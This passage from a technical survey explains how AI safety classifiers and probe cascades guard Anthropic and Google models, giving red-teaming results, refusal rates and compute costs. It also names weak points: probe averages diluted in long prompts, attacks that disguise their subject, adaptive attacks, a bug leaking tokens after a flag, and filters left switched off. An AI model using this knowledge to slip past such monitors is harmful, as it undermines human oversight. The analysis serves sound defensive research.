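The response classifier gives a new score after every token, predicting whether the complete response will be harmful. During training, the score gradually changes from the latest prediction to the highest one so far. This matches how the system uses the classifier, since a single score above the threshold stops the response.

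Anthropic measured the effect of each layer on a sample of prompts from its red-teaming. With safety training alone, about 14% of the prompts drew harmful answers. The prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the response classifier cut it to 0.5%, so the second guard stopped about three quarters of what got past the first. That first figure is low partly because the testers had often softened the original question to get past the classifiers.

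The system's two best-known results, robustness to human red-teaming and a low refusal rate, come from different versions, so the 2025 paper doesn't show that one version had both. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and no report showed it answering all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Although the later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, it was tested with automated attacks and no comparable human red-teaming.

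### A first stage that can't refuse

The 2026 successor replaced the two classifiers with the exchange classifier described earlier. Because that classifier needed more compute, Cunningham and colleagues turned it into a cascade. A smaller classifier screened every exchange, and about 10% went on to a second classifier that used three times as much compute.

Anthropic's first stage could only flag requests for the second stage, which decided whether to refuse them. A false alarm at the first stage used some computation, but the user got a refusal only if the second stage agreed. Anthropic could therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from its internal tests. GuardChain instead set its band around the middle of LightGBM's scores, without checking how many new attacks would fall below it.

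The cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. A more efficient second-stage model accounts for a factor of three, and the cascade itself for a factor of about two. The first stage limited the saving because it ran on every exchange. If the second stage uses 1 unit of computation per exchange it checks, the first uses about 0.33. The second stage checks only 10% of exchanges, so it averages 0.10 units across all of them. The first stage therefore uses about 77% of the total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

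### Linear probes

To reduce that cost, Anthropic replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, which the model computes for each token anyway. At token t, the probe calculates:

score = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

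A probe needs access to the protected model's internals, so it is not strictly an external guard. SIREN has the same limitation when it reuses the protected model's activations. A probe is also specific to one model, so the developer has to train a new probe when that model changes.

Training is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge it token by token. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, since it leads to harm half the time. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes:

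- They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't make a whole exchange look harmful.
- They gave more weight to tokens with high scores. The probe can then treat the shared paragraph as harmless without a large penalty, but a confident false alarm is heavily penalised.

In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe when its threshold was set to allow a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the test did not cover attackers who adapt to the probe.

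### The combined system and its results

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a score before it is converted into a probability, so zero means 50%. If the probe gives 2 (88% likely to be harmful) and the classifier gives −3 (5%), the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or 44%. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the separate classifier differed more in how they ranked the attacks than two separate classifiers did. The Apple study's average of reasoning and direct scores works on the same principle.

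In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. The probe uses almost no compute, so average compute is about 0.055 on the scale above, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43.

| System | Computation, older pair = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Refusals on live traffic |
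|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reported 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold, and part of it comes from newer models. If the older pair still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the protected model, as in the 2025 paper, the new system would add less than 1%.

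The improvement in refusals depends even more on the baseline. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% from 2025, but closer to the 0.073% of Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older pair. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Adding the probe mainly reduced computation, and it slightly raised the refusal rate.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. No attack drew answers to all eight forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One attack drew answers to more than five of them, after 30 hours of work. At the older pair's rate of serious vulnerabilities, the same number of attempts would have produced about four, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions since testing the first two systems. The tests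 therefore show that the final system is hard to break, but they don't reliably show that it is harder to break than the others.

Anthropic developed the system and ran this evaluation. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, but peer reviewers don't normally repeat months of red-teaming. They thank the British and American government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but don't give separate results for any of them. The universal jailbreaks mentioned earlier, from experts outside the paid programme, worked against the two-stage cascade. The paper doesn't report a comparable attempt on the final system, so I would treat the absence of a universal jailbreak there as provisional.

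### Google's cascade for Gemini

Google's tests provide separate evidence that probes and language models work well together. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for a guard to identify because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

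The probe cascade uses two thresholds, as GuardChain does. It accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and sends the rest to a language model. When about 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error measure combines missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary requests. The error bars are wide, so the lead over Flash alone is uncertain, but the cascade uses much less computation. Another version with a lower error than Flash used about a fiftieth of Flash's computation.

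A cascade can outperform its second stage alone if the probe correctly classifies some of the cases that the language model gets wrong. This requires the probe's extreme scores to be reliable, and LightGBM's were not reliable on unseen sources.

Long prompts were the main obstacle. If a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which ten are harmful and score 5 while the rest score −1, the average is about −0.99, and a probe that averages its scores would pass the prompt. Kramár and colleagues tried taking the highest score instead, which is 5 here. They also tried averaging over every run of ten tokens and taking the highest average, which makes a single odd token less likely to cause a false alarm. Both designs let them train on short prompts and still detect attacks in long ones. Training on long prompts would have taken more than ten times the resources for similar results.

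Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques, including the probes, do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence. Their study covers only prompts, so it can't show whether a probe on the response would have caught the same attacks later.

### What happens when a deployed classifier flags a request

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the service does next. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, so the safeguards largely determine what the public can do with it. According to the newsletter Natural 20, Fable 5's added safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a copy of it).

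In some of Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer. Software that uses Fable 5 directly gets a blocked response unless its developer has set up a similar fallback. Anthropic estimates that the fallback happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Natural 20.

That limit is a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate in the 2026 paper, but the two figures aren't comparable because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects. A fallback is also less disruptive than a refusal, so a developer can tolerate more false alarms, though they still matter to users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a harmless request being flagged, and reports that Anthropic is trying to reduce such cases while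 keeping its strict approach.

Users can also respond better to an intervention if they know about it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi describes a safeguard against requests for help developing advanced AI models. It would have altered prompts or steered the model without telling the user. Like IntentionReasoner's rewriting, this could have given legitimate users worse answers without their knowledge. Anthropic withdrew the safeguard within 48 hours after strong criticism, and its revised system card describes a fallback to an Opus model for these requests too.

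OpenAI used a different first stage for GPT-5 in 2025. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier decides whether a text is about biology, and one that needs more compute checks only the texts that are. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, as kNNGuard's results suggested. But the first stage also passes harmless biology homework to the second, and it might not pass on an attack that disguises its subject.

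Anthropic also runs stronger classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, in addition to those that block in real time, according to a 2025 safety document from the company. An offline check can't stop the answer it examines, but it could supply the first example that rapid response needs. According to the same document, some users have access to models whose output these classifiers don't restrict.

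Gaps in coverage can matter more than a classifier's accuracy. During the 2025 red-teaming, a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the response classifier flagged harmful content, so one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much longer gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report in August 2026. Contractors are probably a smaller risk than anonymous users, but the later stages of a cascade can't make up for a first stage that isn't running.
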